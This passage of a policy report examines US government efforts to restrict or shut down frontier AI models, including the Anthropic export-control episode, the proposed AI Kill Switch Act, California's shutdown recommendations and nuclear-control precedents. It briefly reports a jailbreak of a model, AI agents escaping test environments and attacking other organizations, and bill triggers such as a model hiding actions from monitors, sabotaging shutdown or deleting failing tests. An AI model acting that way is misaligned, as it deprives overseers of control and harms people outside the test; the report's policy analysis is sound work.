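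A shutdown order works best when the developer can halt its own model remotely. But on the majority's reading, a developer that keeps this control over a model it sells to the Pentagon could be a supply chain risk for that reason.

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Such petitions rarely succeed, but on November 20 Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would take the case,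 because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in effect in the meantime.

### The June letter and how it worked

The second confrontation developed much faster. On June 9 Anthropic announced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for public use. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model anywhere or giving any foreign person access to it, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

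Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) skip ordinary rulemaking. Companies normally check the published Export Administration Regulations to see whether their product, destination and customer require a license. If BIS sees a risk that the published rules miss, it can privately notify one company by letter that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public draft or comment period, and does not bind competitors. The company can apply for a license, but the requirement works as a ban until it gets one. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to control sales to particular Chinese customers. The letters often precede a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to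 the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The government did not publish the June letter, so lawyers writing in the first days had to guess at its legal basis. Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick had cited two provisions:

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
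- 15 C.F.R. 744.22 lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

The second provision fits the order badly. It concerns the intelligence services of a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

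The order became a worldwide withdrawal because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Export law defines a foreign person, roughly, as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, but an internet address shows at most which country a user is in. The company also had little time to build a better check. Mondaq's *License To Model* puts the deadline at 90 minutes, but the article is not fully reliable because it confuses Mythos 5 with a model from April. An official drafting a restriction order therefore needs to know what the company can technically do in the time allowed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that controls on foreign employees could also have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the fault.

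### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute started with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had evidence of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, in Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the evidence on to officials.

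David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's version. He said a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated a jailbreak, and officials then asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused even though the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and the government reluctantly resorted to export controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business the company's "recklessness" was to blame.

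Anthropic described a much smaller problem, in which a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said the government had known of these before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic also complained that the government had not given it specific details of its national security concern, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

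Both sides accepted that somebody had got past the safeguards, but they disagreed about how much harm this made possible. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could hardly judge.

Commerce restored access in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The public model, Fable 5, remained unavailable. On June 30 the department terminated the whole directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic began restoring access.

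Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards by then, but that does not settle who was right about the jailbreak. The company may have fixed a serious fault, or officials may have wanted a face-saving way to reverse an overreaction. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, leans toward the second explanation because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere throughout.

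### Is access to a model an export?

The directive's legality depends largely on whether letting a foreign person use Fable counts as an export. American law defines an export as sending an item out of the country. It also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Fable user in Toronto or Texas sends in a prompt and gets text back, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the servers.

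BIS's past practice counts against the directive. The bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. It explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown infers that Congress saw a need for new authority, which Lutnick appears to have assumed he already had. This is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power they think already exists.

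The government could answer, among other ways, by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this, so access arguably lets some of the technology leak out. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can, with great effort, reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer executes, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If being able to reconstruct source code does not count as a release, being able to distill a model probably does not either.

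Rozenshtein raises another theory, that the model's answers are the export. The law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory avoids the argument over release because the user plainly receives the answers. However, the letter restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, so the legal question again depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

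Model weights fit the definition of technology best. A Biden administration rule put some weights on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.

The legal text and BIS's practice seem to favor the challengers, at least against an order this broad. They might still have lost, because judges tend to defer to the government on national security and the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger would probably have to show that the department had exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

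One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on June 23. The American company builds tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, it asked the court to vacate the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its statutory authority and that the model counts as informational material, which sanctions law exempts. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because AI moves too fast for a company that falls behind to catch up.

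The department ended the directive a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on whether access is an export. When an agency lifts a short order before a judge can hear the challenge, the legal question stays open for the next order. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said afterwards that the real issue was whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

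### The Super Intelligence Force and the threat of further controls

On October 4, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), they have 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, and are to consider how it could respond better to AI incidents under existing authorities. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started the 120 days. That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027.

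The Super Intelligence Force cannot itself order a company to stop a model, because a presidential task force has no more legal power than Congress has given the agencies behind it. It can collect information and refer a case to an agency that can act. Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability". Its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the leaders warned developers that week that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action.

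*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) summarizes an interview with The Information in which Michael described the possible consequences. When asked, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited past limits on exporting encryption and added that the executive branch has many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. As proof that the government would act, he said it had placed Anthropic under export controls within two hours of the company refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

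His remarks make letters like the one sent in June a standing threat, which may undermine the reporting system he is building. A developer that promptly reports a jailbreak gives officials grounds for another letter. It might still report if it knew which faults would lead to an order, but the government has not published a standard for this.

### Notice, reasons, rivals and restart

Under FASCSA, a supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, but the head of an agency can postpone these steps for an urgent national security interest, as Hegseth did in March. The D.C. Circuit accepted the urgency, partly because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. That urgency is hard to reconcile with the 180 days the Pentagon gave itself to remove Claude, or with its continued use of the model. In June, by the government's account, officials gave some informal warning by first asking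 Anthropic to act. Customers such as Legion had no warning, and a hospital or utility that relied on the same models would have had none either.

The March designation at least came with formal findings, which two courts could test against the statutes. Lutnick's letter cited legal provisions but did not describe the danger. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak would help people use it. But the government could have described the type of harm and the fix it wanted without revealing the method. That description would also have let other developers check their models for the same fault.

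It is harder to judge whether the government treated Anthropic and its rivals equally. An "is informed" letter is designed to bind one company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the Mythos restriction, another developer announced that it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. That developer negotiated before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after launching. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, which makes it easier to suspect a political motive. The directive may also have an innocent explanation, since officials had a demonstrated jailbreak for Fable 5 and, by their account, Anthropic had refused to fix it. The two courts disagreed about retaliation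 in the March dispute, and no court has considered it for the June letter.

Neither episode produced a rule for when a restricted system may return. Lutnick wrote on June 26 that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for the trusted partners, but the department published no standard that other companies could try to meet. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that the June 30 settlement covered only those two models, so any developer could face a similar order over its next one. Anthropic may be unable to negotiate an end to the Pentagon designation. Michael said in his October interview that the company's return was not up for discussion.

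## Proposed laws for ordering an AI shutdown

Two proposals from 2026 would create a power designed for AI, unlike the statutes that officials used against Anthropic. The AI Kill Switch Act is a House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, who introduced it on July 23. "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", a set of recommendations from California's government, is dated November 16. Both deal with restriction orders and lockdowns rather than seizure, and neither is law.

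### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 giving the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order an AI shutdown. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that helps defend civilian networks.

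The bill covers few companies. An AI system counts only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. A company counts only if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Because the computing threshold is in dollars and computing tends to get cheaper, the law could stop covering a model as it ages. The Secretary could correct for this, since the bill requires the department to update both definitions every year.

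The revenue test would probably miss the mid-sized firm in the Brown University hypothetical, whose agent the model's developer cannot switch off.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

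The Secretary could give an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
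- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth could be very broad, because a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and few people would call that an emergency. The main limit on the Secretary is a separate requirement that the ordered action be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. This wording leaves out the harm an order might do to the system's users. The Secretary has to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general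 rules, but the bill does not repeat that duty for individual orders.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, which is the data a running system records about its own operation. It must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress. These duties go well beyond current state laws, which require developers to report incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). But the duty to preserve evidence begins only with the order, so it would not save logs that a company had already deleted.

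A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, in both cases after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system and could hardly survive the higher fine for long. A company that earns $50 billion a year from its system takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to keep running it. For a company of that size, the more serious threat is probably a lawsuit by the attorney general, to whom the Secretary can refer a violation. The bill does not let officials switch a system off themselves. They could send an order to the data center's operator only if that operator also sells access to the model and meets the revenue threshold.

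### How a company could contest an order

The bill sets out the following steps for review:

1. The order takes effect, and the company must comply.
2. Within 48 hours, the company may petition the Secretary to reconsider. The petition does not suspend the order.
3. Within five days of the petition, the Secretary must decide. If the Secretary does not answer, the law treats the silence as a refusal.
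4. Within 60 days of the order, the company may petition the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

A company that petitions would therefore have the department's answer in about a week, though from the same official who gave the order. The bill does not require a company to petition before going to court. Skipping the petition might be better, because federal courts usually decline to hear a case while the same party's request for reconsideration is pending at the agency. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and does not specify whether the judges may suspend the order in the meantime. Judges can ordinarily do so if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

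Only the company that received the order can use this route. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June directive, would need another basis for a lawsuit.

More seriously, the bill sets no expiry date for an order, does not require the Secretary to lift it after the danger has passed, and provides no procedure for asking the Secretary to do so. A company that repaired the fault in the third month would already have missed both deadlines for review and would have to negotiate its restart, much as Anthropic did in June.

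### California's recommendations

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to build a shutdown mechanism. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires them to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53, unlike the vetoed bill, does not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down a model.

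Newsom returned to the idea on September 18, 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other organizations. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend, among other things, how to require a kill switch. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists four outside experts who advised on the resulting report, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation.

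The report gives the developer first responsibility for containing a fault. The state would intervene only when the danger is grave and the company is unable or unwilling to act, Al Bayan reports. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News. Their order would take effect immediately, pending court review, and the developer could ask a judge for a temporary injunction against it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures needed to remove the threat and rescind a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

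| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence | State officials, if the developer cannot or will not act |
| Trigger | A covered incident that has occurred outside structured testing | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control |
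| Measures | Proportionate to the incident, from suspending one account to a full shutdown | The least restrictive that remove the threat, with a full shutdown as the last resort |
| Duty to preserve evidence | Weights and telemetry, once the order arrives | An official inquiry after each order; the legislature would have to define what developers must keep |
| Review | Petition to the Secretary, then to the D.C. Circuit | Court review, with a possible temporary injunction |
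| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | For the legislature to set |
| End of the order | No provision | When the imminent danger has passed |

The California report also covers preparation in more detail than the House bill. Developers would have to write containment plans with their cloud providers, covering how to halt training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent bodies would test the plans periodically, partly to check that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The House bill does not require such tests, and none of the measures it lists is aimed specifically at a training run.

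The two texts also differ on how soon companies would have to report incidents to officials. The House bill gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident. If that rule had applied in July, OpenAI could have waited until August 4, two weeks after it told the public about the Hugging Face break-in. California's report would shorten the state's own 15-day limit to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. A shorter deadline may be the easiest improvement to the House bill, since an emergency power is of little use if officials learn of the emergency two weeks late.

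California's trigger is vaguer. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, objects that "emergency" is a matter of judgment rather than measurement, which leaves officials to decide under pressure with whatever evidence they have. The legislature could borrow a figure from existing state law, which defines a catastrophic risk partly by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That is at least five times as many deaths and ten times as much damage as the House bill requires for its second kind of incident. But California's officials could act on the prospect of such a disaster, whereas the Secretary would have to wait for the harm itself or for one of the other three kinds of incident.

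The report separately recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would be a standing limit on research rather than an emergency order.

### Three tests of the House bill

When Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, they cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the hacking abilities that had led the Commerce Department to restrict Anthropic's models in June. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that they intended the bill to address these incidents. But the text Lieu published has a print date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and it fits neither event well. Nobody had died in the June dispute, and a model that a person has tricked into helping is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own.

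#### An unreleased internal model

The proposed law may not cover a powerful model that a developer runs only on its own premises for its own research, even if the model begins to evade the company's monitoring. This depends on how a court reads the definition of a covered company, which must offer "such technology" to others and earn $500 million from it. If those words refer to the particular model, as Broadband Breakfast assumes, an unreleased model is outside the law because it has no customers and no revenue.

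A broader reading is possible because the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of computing and does not mention release. A developer that qualifies through its commercial models might therefore have to obey orders about any large model it runs. The Secretary would surely argue this, but a company facing an order could reply that Congress chose to apply the revenue test to the technology rather than to the whole firm. The Secretary could try to settle the point when updating the definitions, though a court might reject a rule that went beyond the statute.

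#### A test that escapes its sandbox

Under the bill, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment. Officials could argue that agents leave the controlled environment when they reach the open internet, so anything they do after that is not red-teaming. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were still working on an assigned evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, and a company could plausibly call that a structured test that went wrong.

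Some exclusion for testing makes sense because testers regularly try to get models to hide their abilities or resist a shutdown, to find out whether they will. Without an exclusion, every successful experiment would count as a covered incident, and companies might run fewer of them. Congress could protect this testing but end the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers or people outside the test.

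#### A danger foreseen but not yet realized

The Secretary has to determine that a covered incident "has occurred" before issuing an order. If evaluators found that a model about to go on sale could disable a regional power grid, the Secretary could not order the company to withhold it. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only when describing the capabilities that companies might have to maintain.

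Three of the four kinds of incident can happen before anyone is hurt, which narrows the gap. A deployed model that hides its actions from a monitor, for example, already meets the bill's trigger. But developers will often discover this behavior during testing, where the exclusion applies. Because of that exclusion and the requirement that an incident has already happened, the bill would work best against a commercial model that misbehaves in ordinary use, and would be much weaker against the dangers that evaluations are supposed to catch early.

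### Objections to a mandatory shutdown mechanism

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the bill as policy inspired by science fiction. Its more serious charge, made in the title, is that a mandatory switch could cause a disaster if the wrong person used it. A hostile state or an extortionist would value a mechanism that stops a widely used model for everyone, and would need only the credentials of the few employees allowed to operate it.

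The bill partly avoids this danger by leaving the mechanism inside the company. The department would get no switch, so attackers would have no government system to break into and use. Leading developers can also already cut off their users, as Anthropic did in June, so much of the weakness exists with or without the bill. The bill does add the risk of a forged order. Companies would be expected to obey quickly and could face heavy fines, but the bill has no clause on how they should verify that an order came from the Secretary.

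Harm to people who depend on a model is harder to address. Bureau of AI advises companies that use someone else's model to find out in advance what would happen to their operations if the government ordered that model shut down. The bill addresses this harm through its milder steps, especially switching to a backup or an earlier version. These would help a hospital whose software can switch models within minutes, but they would help less if the earlier version had the same fault or nobody had tested the switch. The duty to notify users applies only after the order, when some will already have lost the service.

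Others worry about who would give the orders. In *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, Stan (2026) says the bill's catch is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The Secretary must consult two officials, but both also serve the president and neither can veto an order. Governments abroad are also concerned, because a shutdown ordered in Washington would cut off their own hospitals and companies too. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that after the White House abruptly restricted new models, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

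The sponsors have mostly replied that the power is necessary. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu points out that no law requires AI companies to keep a way to shut down their own systems, even as those systems move from answering questions to carrying out financial transactions or controlling transportation. In response to the suspicion that the bill is hostile to AI, Moran says he wants the technology to keep advancing and regards human control over it as a matter of stewardship.

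Lieu's better reply to fears of political abuse is that the bill would provide a clear process. It would be clearer than the process behind the June letter, because the Secretary would have to identify an incident, keep the response proportionate and explain the decision to Congress, and the company could go to a named court. But the bill does not repeal or limit the export controls that Lutnick used, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could send another letter instead.

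### Where the proposals stand

The AI Kill Switch Act, now numbered H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts on January 3. Otherwise the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats, who will set the chamber's agenda from January, have elected him chair of their caucus. Even if the bill passed in December, the department would have 90 days to write the rules requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability.

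On November 19 three House members, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, released an outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority to stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". That wording would cover a danger that has not yet caused an incident, but the outline has no operative clauses to examine. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, could affect California's plans. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Those categories include the faster reporting and independent testing that would support a state shutdown power, though not the power itself. Trahan has since published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that are more protective, but by late November she had not released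 the bill text.

California's recommendations need legislation to take effect. State lawmakers can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, responded cautiously, saying the company was encouraged that the report advances the discussion of issues such as independent evaluation.

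## When international bodies have controlled private or national facilities

Anyone designing an international power over AI facilities has to rely on precedents from other fields, mainly nuclear energy, chemical weapons and banking. In those fields, outside bodies have occasionally taken control of a company or removed a state's dangerous material, but much more often they have had only the right to inspect.

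### The Baruch Plan and international ownership

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. The American position came from a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific leader of the wartime bomb project, was the board's most influential member. The US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, sets out the two groups' proposal.

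The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspecting national plants would not work, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, and its government could deceive the inspectors. It proposed that an Atomic Development Authority do the dangerous work itself. The authority would own or lease useful deposits of uranium and thorium worldwide, build and operate the production plants, and conduct all research on atomic explosives. States would keep most other research and the safer reactors, under licenses from the authority.

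The authority would have needed no emergency power to seize a dangerous plant, since it would already own every lawful one. Violations would also have been easier to detect, because any state mining uranium on its own would be in breach, whatever its stated purpose. The obvious weakness was that a host state's army could seize the plants on its territory. The consultants proposed spreading the plants among countries, so that a government that seized its share would alarm the others and leave them with plants on their own territory.

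Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised plan on June 14, 1946. It allowed managerial control as an alternative to ownership and barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect violators from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. The veto would stay. The Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach on December 30 by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and a Soviet veto in the Security Council ended its prospects in June 1948.

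The two governments disagreed most about which of them should make concessions first. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its territory and run part of its industry, under an authority where it expected to be outvoted, while the United States still had the bomb. Stalin already had his own bomb program and may never have intended to sign anything that stopped it. The plan's failure is weak evidence about whether international ownership would work, because nobody tried it. It is better evidence that the leading state won't give up its lead without guarantees, and that its rival won't accept guarantees that keep it behind.

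Frontier AI, like the atomic industry of 1946, depends on a few large and expensive sites. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He accepts that the comparison would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training across many smaller sites.

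Ownership is a harder problem now. In 1946 the American government owned the plants and could have signed them over, whereas several private firms share a site like the Abilene data center. The line between safe and dangerous work can also shift. The consultants based theirs partly on the belief that producers could "denature" uranium and plutonium to make them hard to use in bombs, and scientists had to qualify that claim within weeks. With AI, the same chips can be used to train a model one month and to answer customers' questions the next.

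### Euratom and the factory at Lingen

Western Europe came closer to international control of nuclear material a decade later. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957. The treaty made the Community the legal owner of special fissile materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and left companies the right to use them. It also created a supranational body, whose decisions bind companies directly without a further act by their state. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a European Commission legal officer, explains in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that member states transferred to the Commission their sovereign rights over safeguards, the checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

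According to Mildenstein, their main practical reason for agreeing was that the United States, then the largest supplier of nuclear material, insisted that its exports remain traceable and in civilian use. Some governments also saw the system as a way to prevent a German bomb.

Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty allows the European Commission to send inspectors to any place, person or data connected with nuclear material. If they are refused entry, the Commission asks for an order from the president of the European Court of Justice, who has three days to decide. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. Once either order is issued, the host state must ensure that the inspectors get in. This is an emergency procedure, but it covers only entry.

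Article 83 goes further and lets the Commission punish a company that breaks the safeguards rules. In increasing order of severity, the Commission can warn the company, withdraw financial or technical help, place it under outside administrators for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. The Commission and the host state must choose the administrators together.

#### An accidental export

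The Commission used the third sanction in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which made reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes the events. On May 8, workers removed one box of enriched uranium from a loading pallet, left the pallet outdoors near empty containers, and forgot about it. The pallet still held three boxes with about 147 kilograms of low-enriched material. On May 11, another employee loaded it onto an ordinary freight truck with 72 empty containers bound for ANF's parent company in Richland, Washington. The man in charge of the shipment noticed the radioactivity labels, assumed they were out of date, and replaced them with labels marking the containers as empty.

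The uranium went by air from Luxembourg to Seattle. ANF learned it was missing when a routine radiation check in Richland found it on May 15. ANF told the Commission the next day.

The Commission exchanged letters with the company and held a hearing in Brussels on July 13. It concluded that ANF had kept inaccurate records and exported nuclear material without advance notice. It found negligence rather than intent, but considered the breach too serious for a warning, partly because somebody could have enriched the uranium further. On August 1 it ordered four months of administration, limited to safeguards. The administrators could see every document, enter every office, bring in outside help, and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff. They were to check the internal safeguards rules, rewrite them if necessary, and then supervise how staff applied them. ANF kept the rest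 of its business and all its legal responsibilities.

Germany agreed to the appointments in a letter of August 15. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990) put Etienne Van der Stricht in charge, with two deputies, from August 21 to December 21. They therefore started work 97 days after ANF reported the accident.

#### What ANF could contest

Under Article 83, an appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders otherwise. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act does the opposite, requiring a company to comply while it petitions. ANF sued on October 6, and in November the Commission asked the Court to keep the sanction in force. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) granted this request on December 7, two weeks before the administration was due to end.

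The company had a reasonable case. It had received more than 350 consignments from Richland since 1979 and had returned the empty containers every time without such an error. After the accident it had tightened its procedures, on its own initiative and on the regional environment ministry's instructions. It suggested that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. But the judges gave weight to ANF's failure to notice the loss until somebody else told it. They also noted that ANF did not object to the administrators finishing their term, which made the order easy to grant. ANF's remaining pleas in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (1993) were that a sanction requires an infringement that still exists, and that this sanction was disproportionate. The Court dismissed the action more than two years after the administrators had left.

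Lingen shows that an international body can take over one safety function at a private company and leave the rest of the business alone. For AI, outside administrators might take charge of a developer's security team and access to its model weights, with the power to instruct staff, while the company kept selling its products. This would disrupt customers much less than seizing a data center, and the staff who know where copies of the weights are stored would stay in their jobs.

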